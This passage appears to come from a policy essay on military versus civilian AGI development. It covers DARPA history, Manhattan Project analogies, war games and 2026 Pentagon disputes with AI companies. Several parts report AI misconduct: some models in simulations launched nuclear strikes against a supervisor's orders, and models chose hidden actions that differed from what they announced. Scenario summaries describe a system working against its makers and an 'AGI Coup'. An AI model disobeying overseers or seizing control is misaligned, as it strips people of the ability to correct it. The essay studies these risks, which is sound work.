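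DARPA planned the work in layers. Researchers would design faster chips and computers with many processors, and use them to run programs for vision, speech and reasoning. Each armed service would then get a machine that depended on all of these: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle at sea. DARPA intended the requirements of these machines to drive the rest of the research.

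The officials in charge were mostly engineers and computer scientists, and universities and contractors did the work. Outsiders had little influence, but they knew about the work because DARPA published its plan. A new group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility publicly criticized the plan, warning that such systems would fail in situations their programmers had not foreseen, which are common in war. Outsiders could not have criticized the Manhattan Project this way in 1943, because it was secret.

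The critics were largely right about the technology. In 1985 the self-driving vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace, but shadows and changes in the light confused it, and DARPA abandoned it before the end of the decade. Much of the reasoning software consisted of hand-written rules and failed outside the narrow problems it was written for. Speech recognition and parallel computing made real progress, but DARPA never combined the programme's layers because the machines at the top needed abilities that the research underneath could not deliver on schedule. In the late 1980s new managers cut AI funding, and by 1993 what remained had become a programme for fast scientific computing.

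The one time an American military agency, DARPA, led a large push for machine intelligence, it produced useful parts but no general intelligence. This counts against the idea that a state can reach AGI by making it a national priority, since DARPA's researchers still did not know which method would work. It is weaker evidence about the present, when companies have a method that does work and spend far more in a month than DARPA spent in the decade. It also doesn't show how safely the military would handle AGI, because the programme never produced anything dangerous. DARPA found the programme easy to end partly because the results were disappointing, and a project whose models improved every month would be much harder to stop.

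The competitor that prompted it also turned out to be weaker than feared. Japan's project fell well short of its aims, just as Germany, the rival the United States had raced to build the atomic bomb, was nowhere near having one in 1945. American leaders have sometimes been right to fear a competitor, though, and the Soviet bomb arrived sooner than many of them expected.

### How far the bomb resembles AGI

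Writers on AI use the Manhattan Project both as a model and as a warning. The congressional commission that proposed an AGI programme in 2024 borrowed the project's name because of its speed and scale. A December 2026 essay in Common Dreams calls the atomic age a "cautionary tale". It likens the heads of AI companies to Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who argued in 1960 that most survivors of a nuclear war could live normal, happy lives. The essay considers two supposed differences between AI and the bomb, that AI brings private profits and that some AI enthusiasts believe machines ought to succeed humanity, and concludes that many such differences are overstated. Its main point is that scientists are responsible for what they build because they have considerable influence over it.

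The Common Dreams essay *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* quotes Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist who resigned from the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds, as saying that scientists had "a great deal to answer for". His example shows how little one resignation could do, since the work continued without him and the public did not hear why he had left. AI researchers are in a stronger position while they work for competing companies, but in a single secret project their position would be roughly as weak as Leo Szilard's.

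In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina rejected most of the analogy. They pointed out that the hard science came before the project. By 1942 physicists had studied the atom for about half a century and understood fission, so the project was mainly a huge engineering problem. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, which they thought made a crash programme a risky investment. The Strategic Computing Initiative supports their view. Since 2019, though, companies have made great progress without such a theory, largely by training bigger models on more data with more computing power. The lack of a theory has been less of an obstacle to building powerful AI than to predicting and controlling it.

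Their second objection has held up better. The makers of the atomic bomb had a clear goal, and everyone at the first test in July 1945 knew they had reached it. Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, so a project to build it would have no obvious end point, and its leaders could always argue that reaching AGI would take just one more model.

Martin and Halina also pointed out that the war brought the leading physicists together in pursuit of one military goal, whereas AI experts work for rival businesses that want profits. This is still true, so an American president who wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI would have to break up or take over some of the most valuable companies in the world. Martin and Halina saw no AI project with a budget close to that of the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 prices. American laboratories now spend more than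 that without state backing, which removes one of the old reasons for needing a state. Martin and Halina also thought that nothing about AI matched the threat of a Nazi bomb, but many officials in Washington now talk about China as if it were a comparable threat.

They suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison, because it grew piece by piece, began in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid's history resembles the spread of AI through offices much more closely than the bomb's does. But it is a poor guide to the danger of losing control of AI, because power stations have no goals that could lead them to resist being switched off.

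Martin and Halina do accept one similarity, that the specialists who create a technology often have little say in how governments use it, and they cite the Franck Report as proof. The essays in Common Dreams make the same point but otherwise take the analogy much further. Franck's group could only advise, and did so when the bomb was nearly finished. AI researchers who want limits on military use have a better chance of getting them while the Pentagon still has to buy what they make.

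## What war games and scenario exercises found

No government has ever received news that a rival was months away from AGI, so no earlier project shows how one would react. War games simulate this situation. Players take roles such as president, general or company chief, and must choose a response to a crisis presented by a facilitator before time runs out.

War games are good at exposing pressures and overlooked choices. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe them as a way to study human judgement, which makes the discussion afterwards essential, because players then explain how and why they made their decisions. A game cannot show how likely an outcome is. If six groups out of ten ended up at war, that would not mean the real chance of war was 60 per cent, because all ten faced a crisis written by the same few people and none had to live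 with the result.

### Races around a table

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game the next year. Some players run governments, including China's, and others run AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. Control of the most advanced AI is therefore split between states and companies, whose interests often clash. Armed forces take part only through the government teams.

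The game's three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Races repeatedly made the game world less stable. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Computer security mattered a great deal, as one would expect in a race where teams can steal technology.

The game's design explains some of this, because every team sets out to develop radically transformative AI, even if a player would rather nobody built it. The facilitators were also evaluating their own game. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) reports that the designers hoped it would promote "shared visions for beneficial AI" as well as reveal plausible futures. That hope may have made them quick to notice when cooperation would have helped. The finding about fragile agreements is more convincing because it runs against what they hoped to see.

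RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. The players are policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

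*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the question of who should build AGI. First, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. The players must decide how closely the government should work with the company, which holds whatever has been built.

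Players divided according to what they believed about AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured the most aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is a problem for anyone relying on those procedures to keep a national project safe.

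Players often advocated investment and looser energy regulation to help the companies, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. But they could not verify the Chinese timetable or the American company's claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. The need for quick checks seems the most useful finding of the six runs, because it would hold whichever side of the argument was right.

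Two features of the design limit what Two Moonshots can show about cooperation. All the participants advise the American president, and China appears only in the script, so the exercise cannot test whether Beijing would have accepted an understanding. The scenario also starts from the premise that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. Public evidence for that is thin, so the exercise can show only how Americans might respond if there were such a race.

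In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, AI agents that no government or company controls carry out a cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). Players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Viral Uplift, a scenario about biological threats, produced a similar list, which included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better biological surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). Armed forces and intelligence agencies could do much of this work without building AGI.

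The third set of exercises grew out of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. When evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest system is working against its makers, a small committee of company and government officials must choose whether to carry on. In one ending they do, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down, the president transfers rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, and engineers build a system they can control. The better ending involves something close to a centralised AGI project, and it leaves enormous power with the committee.

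Players in the exercises can depart from this story. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game in which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which his character became more capable and better at training its successors. He began by rolling dice to set the AI's goals, since nobody can yet be sure what goals training will produce. An AI that betrays its makers in such a game may do so because of the dice roll, so the number of games that end in betrayal is weak evidence about real systems. Adler also notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The games may therefore be too easy for the human side.

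Starting conditions can also lead to cooperation. In one version, the American government is unusually worried and competent, and leads an international agreement to pause. A player in another game thought that the Chinese team had been too timid and wanted to try again with China pushing for a deal early. Playing the game was useful because it revealed a choice that the team had neglected. It also showed that we can infer little from the fact that no player makes a particular choice. When a critic proposed some strategies missing from the *AI 2027* story, a member of the team behind it found them plausible but said that no player had ever tried them, perhaps for lack of imagination.

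None of these exercises was designed to compare officers with civilians, so they cannot show whether military players would speed AGI up or slow it down. A game could test this by giving several groups of officers and several groups of civilians the same programme, warning signs and Chinese rival, and recording which groups paused. The results of Two Moonshots suggest that the designers would also have to ask players beforehand what they thought AGI could do, because a difference in beliefs might otherwise be mistaken for a difference between officers and civilians.

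### Eight futures without players

Some exercises have no players. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 scenario study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, sorts eight imagined futures by how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "Cold War 2", as RAND summarises it, decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China.

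Three of the other futures have no national winner. In "Wild Frontier", AGI spreads to many states and private groups, and governments struggle to keep order. In "AGI Coup", the system takes power. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", rivalry over AGI leads to a war so destructive that it stops AGI development. In another future, "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI work after a large-scale malfunction.

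Putting one military command in charge of all American AGI work would make "Wild Frontier" less likely, unless foreign developers published their own systems. It would do nothing by itself to prevent "AGI Coup", and if it alarmed China it could make "Mushroom Cloud Computing" more likely. Centralisation would not require the military, since one dominant company would centralise AGI just as thoroughly. Scenarios like these help planners notice that protecting against one disaster may increase the risk of another. They don't show which disaster is more likely. The writers chose to include four bad futures out of eight, so that share is not an estimate of the odds of disaster.

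In the spring of 2025, the think tank CIGI held a similar full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the worst possibilities, but treats its findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also run simulations in which AI models play the leaders. These test AI as an adviser or decision-maker in a crisis. They don't test the military as a developer of AGI, because no soldiers take part and the games don't involve building anything. They are still relevant because an armed force that ran an AGI project would probably ask its own systems for advice, including about its rivals.

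In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models run invented countries. The models included Llama-2 and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Each could negotiate a trade deal, send a message, launch a cyberattack or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first, although peaceful actions remained more common, and that most occasionally did something extremely violent. In a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

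In the most discussed experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models lead two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

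Battlefield nuclear weapons were used by at least one side in 95 per cent of games. That figure is higher than the rate for any single model, because a game counts if either side crosses the line:

| Model | Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | Reached battlefield nuclear use | Reached threats of all-out nuclear war | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
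| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, though eight of the available options were concessions or surrender. When one side took a nuclear action, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. If governments behaved like this, MAIM would be less likely to work, because it depends on threats to make rivals back down.

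GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) treats this as one of its most important findings for policy, because a model that looks cautious in one test may be aggressive in another. An AGI race also sets a kind of deadline, so a government that thought it had six months might get more drastic advice than tests of its system had led it to expect. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

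### How much the rules decided

The scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions was likely to lose for that reason alone. The scenario wording also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the attacker was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated the phrase when it explained why it had to act.

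Each nuclear action in the game also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which always made the action more severe than the model had chosen. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and objects that the totals mix them with the models' own decisions. The objection is fair, because both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents and only Gemini ever chose one deliberately. But accidents cannot explain why all three models so readily used smaller nuclear weapons.

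A later and much larger test gave milder results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Each question was separate, with no score and no opponent. In a crisis, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

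This was not a replication. Only GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, while a question gives it only one. The extra chances explain only part of the difference in results. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a weapon at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, the average length in Payne's study. Payne's models did so in 64 to 86 per cent of games. The rules, the scenarios and the rising tension of a long game probably account for much of the rest.

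The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in policy, since the models sometimes cited a country's own doctrine. Differences caused by the language a model reasons in are harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

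The benchmark's questions about arms control most closely resemble the choice governments would face over an AGI treaty. Gemini refused to cooperate in 69 per cent of its answers, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56 per cent. But the models could only answer yes or no. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. The yes-or-no format may therefore account for much of the apparent hostility to arms control.

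Panda and Reddie suspect that training explains part of the models' aggression. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private meetings that the training data doesn't cover. Officers study many of the same books, but some have also attended those meetings.

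Some evidence suggests that people are more restrained than language models. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated US-China crisis to national-security experts and to language models, and the models were more aggressive. The models are now old, and the experts may have shown more restraint in a game than they would in a real crisis. Still, the experiment is a better guide to how people and models compare than any simulation in which models play only each other.

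Armed forces have begun to put people and AI models in the same war game. In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries faced an adversary played by AI in a fictional Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf system could imitate a state convincingly and were not assessing the attachés' decisions, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). If a model acts more aggressively than the government it represents, officers who train against it will learn to expect aggression and will have one more reason to doubt that a real rival would keep to a pause.

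## How the US military and the AI companies behaved in 2026

In 2026 American officials and AI companies faced real versions of some of the choices that war games simulate. Their decisions give evidence about two predictions in the argument against leaving AGI to scientists and soldiers: that soldiers will put advantage over an enemy ahead of caution, and that scientists will keep building when they have reason to stop. The models involved were well short of superintelligence, so we can't infer from these decisions how either group would handle a system able to escape human control.

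### The Pentagon's strategy of speed

On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future". The memo uses the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage about software, where he tells managers to buy systems with parts they can replace quickly. He was blunter in a speech, saying that the department was "done running a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

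Many of the orders are about speed. The newest models must reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when they choose suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of seven showcase projects will develop AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.

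Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI does not always behave as intended. This may be a reasonable rule for an office chatbot, since a clumsy summary of a supply report does little harm. It would be reckless for a system that humans might lose control of, and Hegseth did not say at what level of capability the rule would stop applying.

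The unclassified memo never mentions AGI, though, and gives the department no part in building it. Hegseth planned to rely on the hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment in AI. His memo is good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders wanted to adopt AI fast, but it does little to show that they wanted to lead its development.

The Pentagon office that has overseen the department's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to a GAO audit (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Meanwhile, the department asked Congress to raise the budget of its autonomous-warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, according to The Cipher Brief. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators that the directive on autonomous weapons needed updating. He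 gave the example of an interceptor in space that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, when a person could be too slow to approve the shot. That is a fair argument for a separate rule on missile defence, and Michael said the policy should allow for different levels of risk.

Many people with defence experience were more worried than the memo suggests. In a survey published in September, dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would lose control of AI, and nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon could be very good at assessing such risks but had avoided the job, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. In October senators from both parties proposed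 new reporting requirements for the department's large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### The quarrel with Anthropic

The January memo also required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days, which made an existing dispute with Anthropic much harder to settle. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Neither side disputes these facts, which come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

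In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of Claude. Anthropic already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence work and offensive cyber operations, and it now dropped most of the remaining limits. It kept only the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered, so a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it seems to. Better models would remove the objection to autonomous weapons but increase the worry about surveillance.

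Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed its product.

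Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to switch. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Congress created the power to exclude risky suppliers in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage by foreign spies, terrorists or other hostile groups.

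### Whether a company should have a veto

The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. A commander under attack should also not have to wait for a company's permission, but according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

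But Anthropic could not have stopped an operation. Its limits existed only in a contract, and if the military broke that contract, Anthropic had the same remedies as any other seller. The company cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot change a model or switch it off after the Pentagon has installed it. It also had no monopoly, since Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

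"Lawful" is also a weak limit where Congress has passed few laws. Many of the restraints on American autonomous weapons come from the Pentagon's own policy, so a contract that allows any lawful use lets the Pentagon set many of its own limits. That is more a reason for Congress to act than for a company to set the rule. Even Robert Maginnis, who took the Pentagon's side in his Fox News piece, called both sides' concerns legitimate. If Congress had passed the limits he wanted, the contract would have mattered much less.

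Both former military leaders and AI company employees supported Anthropic in its court case against the Department of War. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one, stressing that they were acting in a personal capacity. The filings appear in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

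### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Lin found the evidence of danger very weak. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses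 in software. Lin thought nobody who really feared sabotage would have behaved this way. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold Hegseth's other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2010 law, which Lin had applied, concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law before the appeals court covers "any person". The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It also decided that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements, whereas Lin had found retaliation on largely the same record.

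The majority's evidence was weak in places. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority noted Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that a refusal in battle could lead to deaths. But that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the national-security version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates to the software. But according to Lin, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one, and the Pentagon tests the replacement before using it.

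The ruling could matter greatly for AGI. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude might constrain military operations, even if the company never changed the model again. As Katzke and Futerman point out, an AI would need this kind of training to refuse illegal orders. A defence secretary might now treat such training as a reason to exclude the supplier.

At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every frontier model. A power to reject any AI that officials cannot predict could be a valuable safety tool if the Pentagon applied it to all its suppliers, but the Pentagon used it against the supplier that had asked for more limits.

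Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction blocks the ban under the 2010 law, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts.

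### Doing without Claude

According to *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with seven other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller Reflection. The work includes planning operations and aiming weapons more precisely.

OpenAI's contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, so the punishment of Anthropic looks odd. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the government's business. He would be right if OpenAI's limits forbid only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids.

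Something similar had happened in 2018, when Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find targets, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, quickly took over the contract (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Both times, a company's refusal changed who sold the technology much more than it changed what the military did with it. Although competition lets worried researchers leave a reckless laboratory, it also lets a buyer such as the military look for the company that sets the fewest conditions.

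Still, replacing Claude was slow. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could ignore the instruction for the time being.

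The NSA had been using Mythos throughout. Its senior officials argued that losing the model would make it far harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, used in September against calls to slow AI development.

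The Pentagon had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, but one of its own agencies decided that the company's best model, Mythos, was too valuable to lose. This suggests that a military would be reluctant to give up a dangerous but useful system, but the evidence is limited because the officials may not have believed in the threat. They may have kept using Mythos because they thought it was safe and the ban was political, and they might behave differently if their own engineers warned them about a model.

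On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations.

### Government control over the companies

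While the Pentagon was trying to remove companies' limits on its own use of AI, the government was tightening its control over everyone else's use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, as Conner recounts in Lawfare. As a result of the episode, foreigners, including some of the people who had invented Mythos, briefly lost access to it.

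This went far beyond the voluntary arrangement in that month's executive order. It counters part of Aschenbrenner's case for a national project, since the government removed two frontier models from the market without owning the company that made them. It is less relevant to safety, because export controls restrict who may use a technology, and keeping foreigners away from a model doesn't stop it from escaping its American operators.

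In early August officials told the leading developers that the government would review new models before release to check whether they could help someone make biological weapons, or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The reviews do not cover open models, including many from China, whose code users can adapt. An executive at one company thought this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The objection serves the executive's business, but it is largely correct. The United States can achieve little alone, because it can delay an American model but a Chinese company may publish a similar one a few months later.

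The White House preferred cooperation to regulation, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page safety accord. According to CBS News, they promised "four layers of controls and audits" for their models, including internal tests, an audit by an outside firm and a review by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce them.

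A few days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with the industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael. Clayton may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

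Michael has also threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The same Pentagon official negotiates the terms on which these companies sell to the military and helps lead the body that oversees their safety promises. A company that disagreed with him about autonomous weapons would have to consider how he might use his other powers against it.

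In June the government showed that it can restrict frontier AI. This power is useful because it could stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model, but the government could also use it to punish a laboratory for refusing to train one. Congress has not said when officials should use the power, and nobody outside the executive branch has to approve its use.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

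Only one part of the Pentagon, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, has a legal duty to consider AGI specifically. The law creating it, reproduced in AGORA, required the secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026 and requires it to meet at least every three months. Its duties include assessing how advanced AI could affect commanders, including people's ability to override it. It must also set out guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical".

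The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose other members are senior officers and Pentagon officials. It can add people from defence innovation centres, but the law reserves no seat for another department, an independent scientist or a member of the public. This is close to the narrow membership that critics fear in a body planning the military's response to AGI. Congress partly made up for this by requiring the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part of the report due on 31 January 2027.

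The committee was still "nascent" in March, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). Senator Jim Banks wanted it to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, study China's security practices and investigate how someone might sabotage a frontier model. He presented the committee as important for competition with China in his letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

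By early December the committee did not seem to have published anything. It may still have been meeting regularly, since the law requires no public account before the January report. Its advice will come late, because Hegseth ordered the department to put speed first more than a year before the committee's risk-management strategy was due. The committee will also close at the end of 2027, when some forecasters expect AI to be matching the best human researchers. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Pentagon's AI office a continuing duty to prepare for AGI.

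### How far the companies held back

By August, more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the country to slow AI development. On 12 September Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed calls for a slowdown, according to MeriTalk. Népszava reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did too. Their companies continued to release new models during the autumn, which is better evidence than what they said.

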